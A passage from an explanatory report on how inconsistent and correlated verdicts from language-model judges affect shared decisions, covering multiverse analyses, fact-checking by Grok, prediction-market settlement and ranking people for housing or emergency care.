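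The choice most closely associated with the agents' verdicts was how to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. An estimate of 2 is significant at the usual 5% level with a standard error of 0.9 but not with one of 1.2. Two agents can therefore agree on the size of an effect but disagree on whether the data support it. ForkSCOPE's figures show only associations, because nobody assigned the choices at random. Its map of forks also varies from run to run, with the number of forks ranging from about 281 to 317 in ten repeats of the final grouping step.

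The low price of agents also makes it practical to publish the full range of results. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took 343 researchers an estimated 27 person-years. Their method runs a multiverse analysis of a published paper for $28 to $96. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rejects the invalid ones and picks the significance test before anyone has seen a result. A third agent runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code.

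One test covered ten papers from a management journal. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% of the distinct estimates were significant and the typical effect was about half the published size. In another, 95% matched the published direction but only 3% were significant. In a third, 78% went in the opposite direction. The original papers barely discussed many of the choices that mattered most, so readers would have had little warning.

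Miao and colleagues propose a way to show where a single reported result lies in such a range. Their *m-value* is

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, *m* is 0.03. The comparison set for the immigration question was built from 4,392 agent specifications that had passed review, and it cost about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an *m* below 0.05. The expected share would be 5% if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same set.

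A low *m* means a result is unusual, which could be because someone selected it or because the analyst used a better method than most. The value of *m* also depends on what the agents tried. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that no agent tried, and some of those could look extreme for that reason alone.

A published multiverse also depends on a model's judgment of which analyses are defensible. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran its procedure once per paper and acknowledges that different agents might have produced different lists of choices and different results. Gao and Xiao repeated their whole procedure with a model from another company, and the overall assessment matched for six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, none of the 180 specifications was significant under the test the original model picked, but 38% were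 under the second model's test. For another, the second model never proposed a control for existing trends, and the share of specifications supporting the paper rose from 10% to 46%. In every case they saw, leaving a choice off the list made the published conclusion look more robust, so they recommend combining lists from several models.

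## When variation harms a shared decision, and when it helps

Inconsistent verdicts do more harm in some uses than in others. If an AI judge scores an essay 6 on one run and 7 on the next, a student who only wants comments on a draft loses little, but a student who needs a 7 to pass a course could fail by chance.

### Where variation does harm

Some decisions need a single answer. Suppose an insurer and a customer agree to let a language model decide whether a policy covers a claim, and each of them asks it once. If *p* is the chance that one run returns "yes", they get opposite answers with probability

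2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability *p*, two parties who each run it once get conflicting answers 18% of the time when *p* is 0.9 and 50% of the time when *p* is 0.5. With ten parties and a *p* of 0.9, all ten get the same answer only 35% of the time. Parties whose answers conflict then have a second dispute, about which run counts. Two strangers who ask the same question out of curiosity are just as likely to get conflicting answers, but the conflict does them no harm and they will probably never learn of it.

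Variation also matters more near a cutoff. Suppose a program funds every proposal that scores at least 6, and repeated scores for one proposal average 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the proposal fails about 34% of the time. A proposal that averages 8 with the same standard deviation almost never fails.

Two equally good proposals that both average 6.2 get different decisions 45% of the time. The program may not care which one it funds, but the applicants can fairly complain that it treated similar cases differently.

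The odds change again if an applicant can choose among reruns. The chance of getting at least one "yes" in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With a *p* of 0.2, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 67%. The same applies to scores. A proposal that averages 5.5 reaches the cutoff on 16% of single tries, but its best score out of five reaches it 58% of the time. That is not much lower than the 66% chance for a better proposal, averaging 6.2, whose author asks only once. This favors people who have the time and money to keep asking.

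Noise can also look like change over time. If a school scores pupils' writing once a year with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the score of a pupil whose writing stays the same will rise or fall by at least half a point from one year to the next 48% of the time. The average for 400 such pupils will barely change by chance, though it can still shift when the provider replaces the model.

### One verdict for ten consumers, or ten verdicts

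Suppose ten consumers need to know whether a document is genuine, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. They can share one verdict or each get a separate one. Either way, an average of one consumer per document gets a wrong answer, but a shared verdict is wrong for all ten or none, while separate verdicts can be wrong for only some of them.

| | One common verdict | Separate verdicts, unrelated errors | Separate verdicts, repeated errors |
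|---|---|---|---|
| Average number misled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is misled | 10% | 65% | 12% |
| Chance that all ten are misled | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 8% |
| Chance of conflicting verdicts | 0% | 65% | 4% |

If errors are unrelated from run to run, every document has the same 10% risk of a wrong verdict on each run. A single shared verdict is then better when one mistake is enough to cause harm, as when a forger sends the same invoice to ten offices and needs only one to pay. Separate verdicts are better when one correct answer is enough to prevent harm, as when any one of ten inspectors can stop the sale of a dangerous product.

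Real judges probably behave more like the example with repeated errors. In that example, the judge is wrong on every run for 8% of documents, wrong on half the runs for another 4%, and right on every run for the rest. The average error rate is still 10%, but asking separately gives almost the same results as sharing one verdict. All ten consumers are wrong on the same 8% of documents, even though they seem to have ten separate opinions.

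If *e* is the chance of an error on a particular case, then

P(two consumers are both wrong) = (average of *e*)² + variance of *e* across cases

The result is 1% for unrelated errors, where the variance is zero, and 9% for the repeated errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate at which everyone fails the same person by the rate expected if errors were independent. In this example, the ratio is 9.

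### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats. They asked models science and trivia questions, randomly sampled 15 answers to each one, and called an error self-consistent if every sample gave the same wrong answer as the model's most likely response. Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A person who asks again after a wrong answer may therefore be less likely to get a right one from a larger model than from a smaller one. The study tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which are now old.

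Asking a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The 60% and 9.6% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 60% excludes every question that either model got right, and those are the questions on which a second opinion helps. The same study found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

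For a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of the number of independent judges it is worth is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Using different models still provides many more independent verdicts than rerunning one model. With the repeated errors in the table, ρ is 0.89 and ten reruns are equivalent to 1.1 independent verdicts.

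Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why some errors survive a rerun. They consider several firms that train models on one shared dataset. Training again can fix a mistake that comes from randomness in the training process, but it will not help much if the mistake comes from the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants belong to some unusual group, and the dataset contains 100 qualified people. There is a 37% chance that it includes nobody from the group. Every model trained on it may then reject the whole group, so for a member of the group, applying to all the firms may be no better than applying to one. With 300 qualified people in the dataset, the chance that it includes nobody from the group falls to 5%.

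### Where variation is harmless or useful

Noise in the scores rarely changes the decision in clear cases. It also does little harm if someone with different information checks the result. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts, and a human moderator independently makes the same mistake on 10% of those, only 1% of harmless posts are removed. But a moderator who reads the judge's explanation first may adopt its mistake, and one who sees only flagged posts can't catch the harmful posts the judge missed.

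A second chance can lead to approval for people the judge wrongly refused, but also for people it rightly refused. Suppose 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people apply for a benefit, and on each run the judge is wrong about 10% of each group, independently of its other runs.

| Tries allowed | Wrongly refused | Wrongly accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
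| 3 | 0.05 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The second try replaces 4.5 wrongful refusals with 4.5 wrongful acceptances. That is a good exchange for emergency food aid, where a wrongful refusal leaves someone hungry, but a bad one for a license to handle explosives. A third try adds many more wrongful acceptances than it removes wrongful refusals. If the judge's errors repeat as they did for the documents, a second try reverses only about a tenth of the wrongful refusals.

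Applying to several institutions is another kind of second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each hiring one person. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. Sharing a model hurts good applicants whom it underrates, but it also reduces the advantage of people who can send more applications.

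Variation can also produce information. A lender that refuses every applicant of a certain type never finds out whether they would have repaid. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe this lack of exploration as perhaps the most compelling objection to using one algorithm everywhere. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an early run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option. Society identified the better option more often when separate groups kept separate records.

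Hedden and Raghavan add that a little randomness in people's choices can provide enough exploration. Variation between an AI judge's runs could provide it for borderline loans, as long as the lender records which loans people repay. It would not provide any exploration for a type of applicant whom the judge refuses on every run.

### Treating like cases alike

Some researchers count consistent treatment as part of *procedural justice*, the fairness of the process behind a decision. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that rank homeless households for housing services and emergency patients for treatment. The model compares two households or patients at a time, and a separate procedure turns the comparisons into a ranking. When the model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each one's place in the queue depends partly on how the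 procedure happens to resolve the contradiction.

The researchers measure these circles with the *coefficient of consistency*:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

If a coin toss decided every comparison, a quarter of all triples would be circular. In a long list, that is close to the maximum, so ζ would be about 0. If only 5% of triples were circular, ζ would be about 0.8.

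A high ζ doesn't mean that another run would give the same ranking. A judge could shuffle the names at random and then answer every comparison according to the shuffled order. Its answers would contain no circles, but the next run would produce an unrelated order. A milder version of this split appeared in tests of real models, where a Llama model's comparisons had the fewest contradictions within a run, while a Qwen model's rankings were the most stable across runs. A housing agency therefore needs to check both for contradictions within a run and for stability across runs.

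Making a judge repeatable would meet only part of the demand for consistency. Two households in equal need will describe their situations in different words, and Priest found that a paraphrase alone can change a decision. Repeatability doesn't remove bias either, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge "that is biased in a perfectly consistent way."

### One judge across a whole sector

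Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose 2022 article is one of the main ones Hedden and Raghavan criticize, see a danger in too much consistency. They argue that an employer with an arbitrary hiring rule doesn't wrong applicants merely by being arbitrary, because it has no general duty to them to choose efficiently. The moral problem arises when a whole sector uses the same rule. Anyone the rule misjudges is then shut out of the sector, and an arbitrary rule can't justify so great a loss. This can happen even if the rule treats every racial group and both sexes equally.

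If they are right, some disagreement between verdicts is a benefit, because it spreads the mistakes over more people. This conflicts with the demand to treat like cases alike. Both can hold if each institution owes consistency to the people it compares with each other, while variety is valuable between institutions. But when institutions share a judge, its verdicts vary from run to run within each institution as well as between them, and the errors it repeats affect the same person at every institution that uses it.

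Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't increase the number of people left without jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without jobs, however the firms choose. In their example with three candidates and two firms, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out if all rankings are equally likely, whether the firms share a ranking or each make their own. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all.

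This reply holds only if the number of places is fixed. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% still got none, because the models rated applicants similarly. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs.

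Many of the verdicts discussed so far have no quota, so any number of essays can pass and any number of posts can be labelled "false". Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in such settings, and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Their reply therefore works for jobs and university places but gives little reassurance about a shared pass mark.

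Firms also have reasons to act differently even when they have the same information. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that waste interviews because they all pursue the same top-scoring candidates. Overall welfare in the model improves greatly if firms consider their competitors' choices instead of just following the scores. A teacher or a fact-checker has no similar reason to depart from the shared verdict.

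### A better judge can make the group worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) concerns the quality of the decisions rather than who loses out. In its model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can be better off using the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own rankings.

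For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, and each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Each firm gains by switching to the shared ranking, but once both have switched, the two people hired are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 if neither had. The total is lower because when the shared ranking is wrong, the second firm hires from the same mistaken list, while a separate ranking would have given it a chance to avoid the mistake.

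By the same logic, rerunning a judge can help. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that needs to hire two people and can either take the top two from one list or rank the remaining candidates again before the second hire. With the firms' own rankings from the example above, the committee misses the best candidate 14% of the time if it uses one list and 12% if it ranks again. This benefit depends on the second ranking being independent of the first, but a rerun of a language model repeats many of the first run's mistakes.

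The loss in the example is tiny, and later work suggests it can't become very large when firms are free to choose. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the best achievable total is at most twice what such firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that in the hiring markets it models, sharing an algorithm does not seem to "pose a grave risk to the overall welfare."

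Hedden and Raghavan's other answer is to combine the separate rankings into a single shared one. In their simulations, firms made slightly better hires when they all used the average of their estimates than when each used its own. Both methods produced better hires than having every firm use one firm's estimate. The advantage comes from having several sources of information, and a shared judge can keep that advantage by combining sources that make different mistakes.

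Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with real résumés, using human ratings as the measure of quality. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest top-rated applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did. In this test, accuracy mattered more than having the most varied judgments.

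### Lotteries, deliberate and accidental

If some randomness is good, an institution could add it on purpose. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that people can have a claim to a good because they need or deserve it, and that they keep that claim even when someone else's is slightly stronger. If two patients need one kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always giving it to the first leaves the second with no chance of getting it. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim respects both claims to some degree.

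The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. A patient who needs a medicine only to save a finger could win it over a patient who might die without it. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving places outright to the applicants with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only near the cutoff. If there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the top eighth of applicants might get half the places, and the next quarter of applicants would draw for the rest.

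One test of the partial lottery used Swiss unemployment data, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this measure by only 0.8%. In a separate simulation, when there were at least three institutions, giving up 2% of the expected benefit led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every institution refused.

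Lotteries near a cutoff can also save reviewers from long discussions of small differences in quality. Several research funders have adopted them for this reason, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). But in some designs, a tiny change to one review can turn a certain award into a lottery among all the applicants. The paper proposes a rule under which an applicant's chance of an award changes gradually with the score.

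Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when claims are unequal, because it might instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They also show that more randomness can move a decision further from Broome's ideal. If two people's fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person outright would be closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

A judge's rerun variation can partly resemble the lottery that Jain and colleagues want, because the chance of passing rises smoothly with the average score. With a cutoff of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a proposal that averages 5.8 passes 34% of the time and one that averages 6.2 passes 66% of the time. But these chances depend on the judge's opinion rather than the strength of the claim, so an applicant whom the judge misunderstands on every run has no chance. Anyone who can ask again also gets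 extra chances, and if the program funds everyone who passes, its total spending varies at random.

Jain and colleagues argue on similar grounds that human inconsistency is no substitute for a planned lottery. Nothing ensures that it distributes chances according to people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups. The objection applies equally to language models. An institution that wants a lottery would do better to finalize the scores first, publish the odds and hold the draw itself.

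The case for lotteries also applies only to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant's guilt depends on the evidence and not on a comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning rules out a lottery for fact-checks and for disputes over who won a bet. Giving one person a correct verdict doesn't leave fewer for others, so choosing at random can't make the outcome fairer.

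## Shared model judges in use: fact-checks, market settlement and triage

On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post, tag the AI assistant Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually replies publicly within about a minute. Each person who asks gets a separate verdict, even when hundreds ask about the same post.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. They also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies, so the reply a person happens to get can affect what they believe.

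Two people who get opposite answers from Grok about the same post will probably never find out, because few people see more than one answer. In a sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) found that Grok's replies usually reached small audiences and that 76.8% of users asked only once.

### One video, 312 replies

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The person who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies. The Digital Forensic Research Lab compared these replies in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

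At first, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed damage at a different airport. The rest disputed the video or offered another explanation. Two replies picked at random from this period would disagree on whether the damage was real about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). Some contradictory replies appeared within the same minute. Some replies also said the video showed the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

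The 45% doesn't measure rerun variation, because the requests weren't identical. Users phrased their questions differently and asked at different times, and Grok could draw on new information as it appeared. The clearest example is the Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, which eventually appeared under the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few later replies still treated the footage as real. It is an improvement when a verdict changes because of better evidence. The contradictions within a single minute are closer to rerun variation, since little new evidence could have appeared, but the users' wording still differed and Grok may have found different pages.

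Grok was much more consistent on another viral post from the same week, which said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies, and all of them said that Grok could not verify the claim. The post made its claim in words, so Grok had no footage to misread, and declining to decide was reasonable.

Similar contradictions appeared during the war that began in February 2026. Chandra's *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (2026) reports that Grok gave three conflicting locations for one video of an attack on an Iranian school. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of people pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, a son of Iran's Supreme Leader. Grok identified it as fake in some replies and treated it as real in others. For some videos, Grok's answer also depended on the language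 of the question. Journalists and fact-checkers picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often Grok contradicts itself.

### Evidence that arrives late

Much of the variation in Grok's verdicts probably comes from what it finds when it searches. ASL19, the organization behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the 2026 war began, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. If one person asked Grok about a video just before Factnameh checked it and another asked just after, they could have received replies based on different evidence.

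New evidence doesn't always change a chatbot's answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to several chatbots, published fact-checks, and then asked again. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to correct their answers about some AI-generated images of Earth, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

Corrections also tend to come after most of the questions have been asked. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 36,675 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026, concerning 29,294 posts. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. In 55 cases, the note appeared before anyone asked Grok.

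Grok may be reducing the supply of notes that could correct it. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which the number of contributors, notes and ratings fell below the projected trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. This comparison can't rule out other causes.

Grok can also be consistently wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly identified an altered photo from a White House dinner as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini did not accept it as real, and Microsoft's Copilot found the evidence insufficient. A user who doubted Grok's answer would have learned more by asking one of the other models than by asking Grok again.

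### When two bots check the same post

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of the same posts. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts, gave opposite verdicts (one true, one false) on 13.6%, and differed by less on the remaining third. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats, so the two parties' supporters were to some extent relying on different judges.

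On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers use through an API did better than the public bot. A later version of the study covers 188 posts, and Wack and Warren report that it found 57.9% agreement between Grok-3 and a fact-checker, compared with 59.3% between fact-checkers. The gap narrowed partly because the fact-checkers agreed less often on the larger sample. Since professionals match each other only about six times in ten, many of these posts have no settled verdict against which to judge a bot.

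Wack and Warren's own data show much higher agreement between models than the 2025 comparison, but most of the difference probably comes from how agreement was counted. They took a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge the same posts. Among the claims it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures leave out every case in which either model gave an in-between answer. Leaving such cases out of the 2025 comparison would raise its agreement from 52.6% to as much as 79% (52.6 / 66.2).

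Of the posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Other reasonable ways of choosing one verdict per post changed this share by less than a percentage point. The total is therefore reliable, but it is a poor guide to individual posts because contradictory replies can cancel out. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced a public dashboard with a similar limitation. It shows the median Grok reply for each heavily questioned post, so it could show a correct verdict for the airport video even though a third of the early replies were wrong.

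### Five models and the same 997 claims

The data from X cannot separate the effect of the model from the effects of wording, timing and evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, comes closer. It gave five leading models the same text for each user-submitted claim and the date on which to evaluate it. The models could search the web and chose one of five verdicts from "True" to "False".

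All five models gave the same verdict on 37% of the 997 claims. On another 40%, the verdicts differed by one step, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On the other 23%, they differed by two or more steps, including 3% on which one verdict was "True" and another was "False". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 when the verdicts were treated as ranks.

Lenz's headline figure of 63% disagreement counts every claim on which the five models did not all give the same label. Two models gave different labels on about 37% of claims, on average across the ten pairs. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, at 24%, and highest for Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, at 51%.

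Some of that disagreement comes from how the models use the scale. Gemini labeled 60% of claims "True" and Sonar 32%, but the figures are 67% and 60% if "True" and "Mostly True" count as one category. When at least three models chose "True", all five did so 54% of the time, compared with 5% for "Mostly True". A platform that used three labels instead of five would show readers fewer contradictions.

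The models' stated confidence gave little indication of when they would disagree. They rated their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, and their confidence ratings agreed much less (alpha of 0.44) than their verdicts did.

Each model judged each claim once, so some of the differences between models may come from run-to-run variation. Web searches could also return different pages to different models. Claude Fable 5 gave no usable answer on 145 claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied answers for 142 of them, so one of the five judges combined answers from two models. Nobody established the correct verdicts. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that a single model isn't enough.

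### Settling bets

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders on both sides depend on the same verdict about whether it happened.

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, uses a system called UMA to settle bets. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the outcome stands. A dispute can go to a vote among people who hold UMA's digital tokens. One contract asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025, and attracted more than $200 million in trading. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. The token holders voted "No", and traders who had bet on "Yes" complained that the process was subjective and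 that too few people controlled it.

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an article from the technology investor a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes letting a language model make such decisions. Whoever creates a contract would name an exact model version and prompt. A blockchain would store both, so nobody could change them later and traders could read them before betting. At settlement, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would decide who got paid. Hall argues that the model doesn't need to be perfect as long as it is predictable.

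Fixing the model version and the prompt prevents differences caused by model updates or wording, but the same prompt can still produce different answers on different runs. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of returning "Yes" on a contract, and the official run returns "Yes". If 50 traders who bet on "No" each run the same prompt once, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them gets a "No". That trader can then show that the agreed model and prompt also produced the opposite answer. The contract would have to specify in advance which run counts. If the model searches the web, a later run may also find different pages, including articles about the dispute itself.

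Even if traders knew how often the model would give each verdict, using it to settle the market would make the market less informative. Suppose everybody knows exactly what Zelensky wore, and the model would call it a suit on 60% of runs. A contract that pays $1 if the ruling is "suit" is then worth about 60 cents, and that price reflects the model's inconsistency instead of the likelihood of an event.

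The choice of prompt also matters, because models' answers to questions of interpretation, such as whether a jacket counts as part of a suit or whether an insurance policy covers landscaping, can depend on the form of the question. A market creator who also planned to trade could test many prompts and commit to a favorable one. Traders could protect themselves by testing the prompt before they bet, but only if they thought of the right scenario. The model may also become unavailable before a long contract settles, since providers often retire a version within a year or two.

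### Models on disputed markets

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed and UMA had since resolved. Each model could search the web and judged each contract three times. The table shows how often each model's majority answer matched UMA's decision and how often all three of its answers were the same. The last column is an estimate from the published counts.

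| Model | Matched UMA | Same answer three times | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% | 8% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% | 9% |

Traders could still dispute some results from the two most consistent models. At a 3% disagreement rate, a trader who reran the judge on each of 100 disputed contracts would expect about three results to differ from the official ones. Consistency also didn't guarantee agreement with UMA. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer on reruns much more often than GPT-4o did, but it matched UMA less often.

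A model can match UMA and still be wrong, as the suit contract shows. The study doesn't compare the models with a judge that always answers "No", which would never vary between runs and might match UMA quite often. The researchers also relied on a prompt to keep the models from using information published after UMA's decision. If a model found an article reporting the outcome, its answer would look both accurate and stable.

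Creators could rewrite troublesome contracts if they knew in advance which ones would be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which had later led to disputes, and asked them to predict which ones. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports. Reading the rules carefully therefore won't identify most of the contracts on which a model judge is likely to give different answers from run to run.

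### Panels of models

A market could also ask several models and combine their answers. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tried this on 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B received the same search results for each question, so differences in their answers didn't come from different evidence.

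The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right on 83.4%, a gain of about 12 questions. Three judges who were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated errors would reach 91% by majority vote. The gain was small because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, which by the formula for correlated judges makes the three equivalent to only about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones.

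Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any of the three models alone. Each model gave an answer with its reasoning, read the others' answers and could then change its own. Kota attributes the drop to confident wrong answers, which led other models to change correct ones. The debate increased agreement between the models, but that agreement was not evidence that their answers were right.

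Agreement was more useful when the models had answered independently. On 47% of the questions, all three gave the same answer with high confidence, and 97.9% of those answers were right. On the other questions, the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. This rule would still have settled about 12 questions wrongly, so a market that adopted it would need a way to appeal unanimous verdicts.

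The questions were also easier than Polymarket's disputes, since most were ordinary contracts that nobody had contested. Accuracy was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on both cryptocurrency and companies. No money depended on a model's answer in either study. If it did, traders would have a reason to publish misleading pages for the model to find, and accuracy on past contracts doesn't measure how well a judge would resist such manipulation.

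### Ranking people for housing or emergency care

If a homelessness agency used a model to rank households, all of them would also depend on the same ranking, and none would see where another run would have placed them. Pokharel and colleagues tested models on this task and on ranking emergency patients, but only in an experiment with old records, and the rankings did not affect anyone's housing or treatment.

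The models compared two people or households at a time. Such comparisons can form circles, where A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, falls from 1 toward 0 as circles become more common. With only three households, ζ is 0 if their comparisons form a circle and 1 if they don't.

Suppose two judges each compare three households in two separate runs.

| | First judge | Second judge |
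|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A over B, B over C, A over C | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Run 2 | B over A, C over B, C over A | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| ζ in each run | 1 | 0 |
| Final rankings | A, B, C, then C, B, A | A, B, C both times |

The first judge's answers are consistent within each run, but the household at the front of the queue in one run is at the back in the next. The second judge's ranking stays the same only because its answers contradict each other in the same way in both runs and the agency breaks ties alphabetically.

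For longer lists, an agency can count the circles without looking at every group of three. If household *i* wins *w*ᵢ of its comparisons and the judge has compared every pair among *n* households, then

number of circles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1) / 2

The first term is the number of groups of three. In the example, the first judge gives the households two, one and no wins, so the sum is 1 and there are no circles. The second judge gives each household one win, so the sum is 0 and there is one circle.

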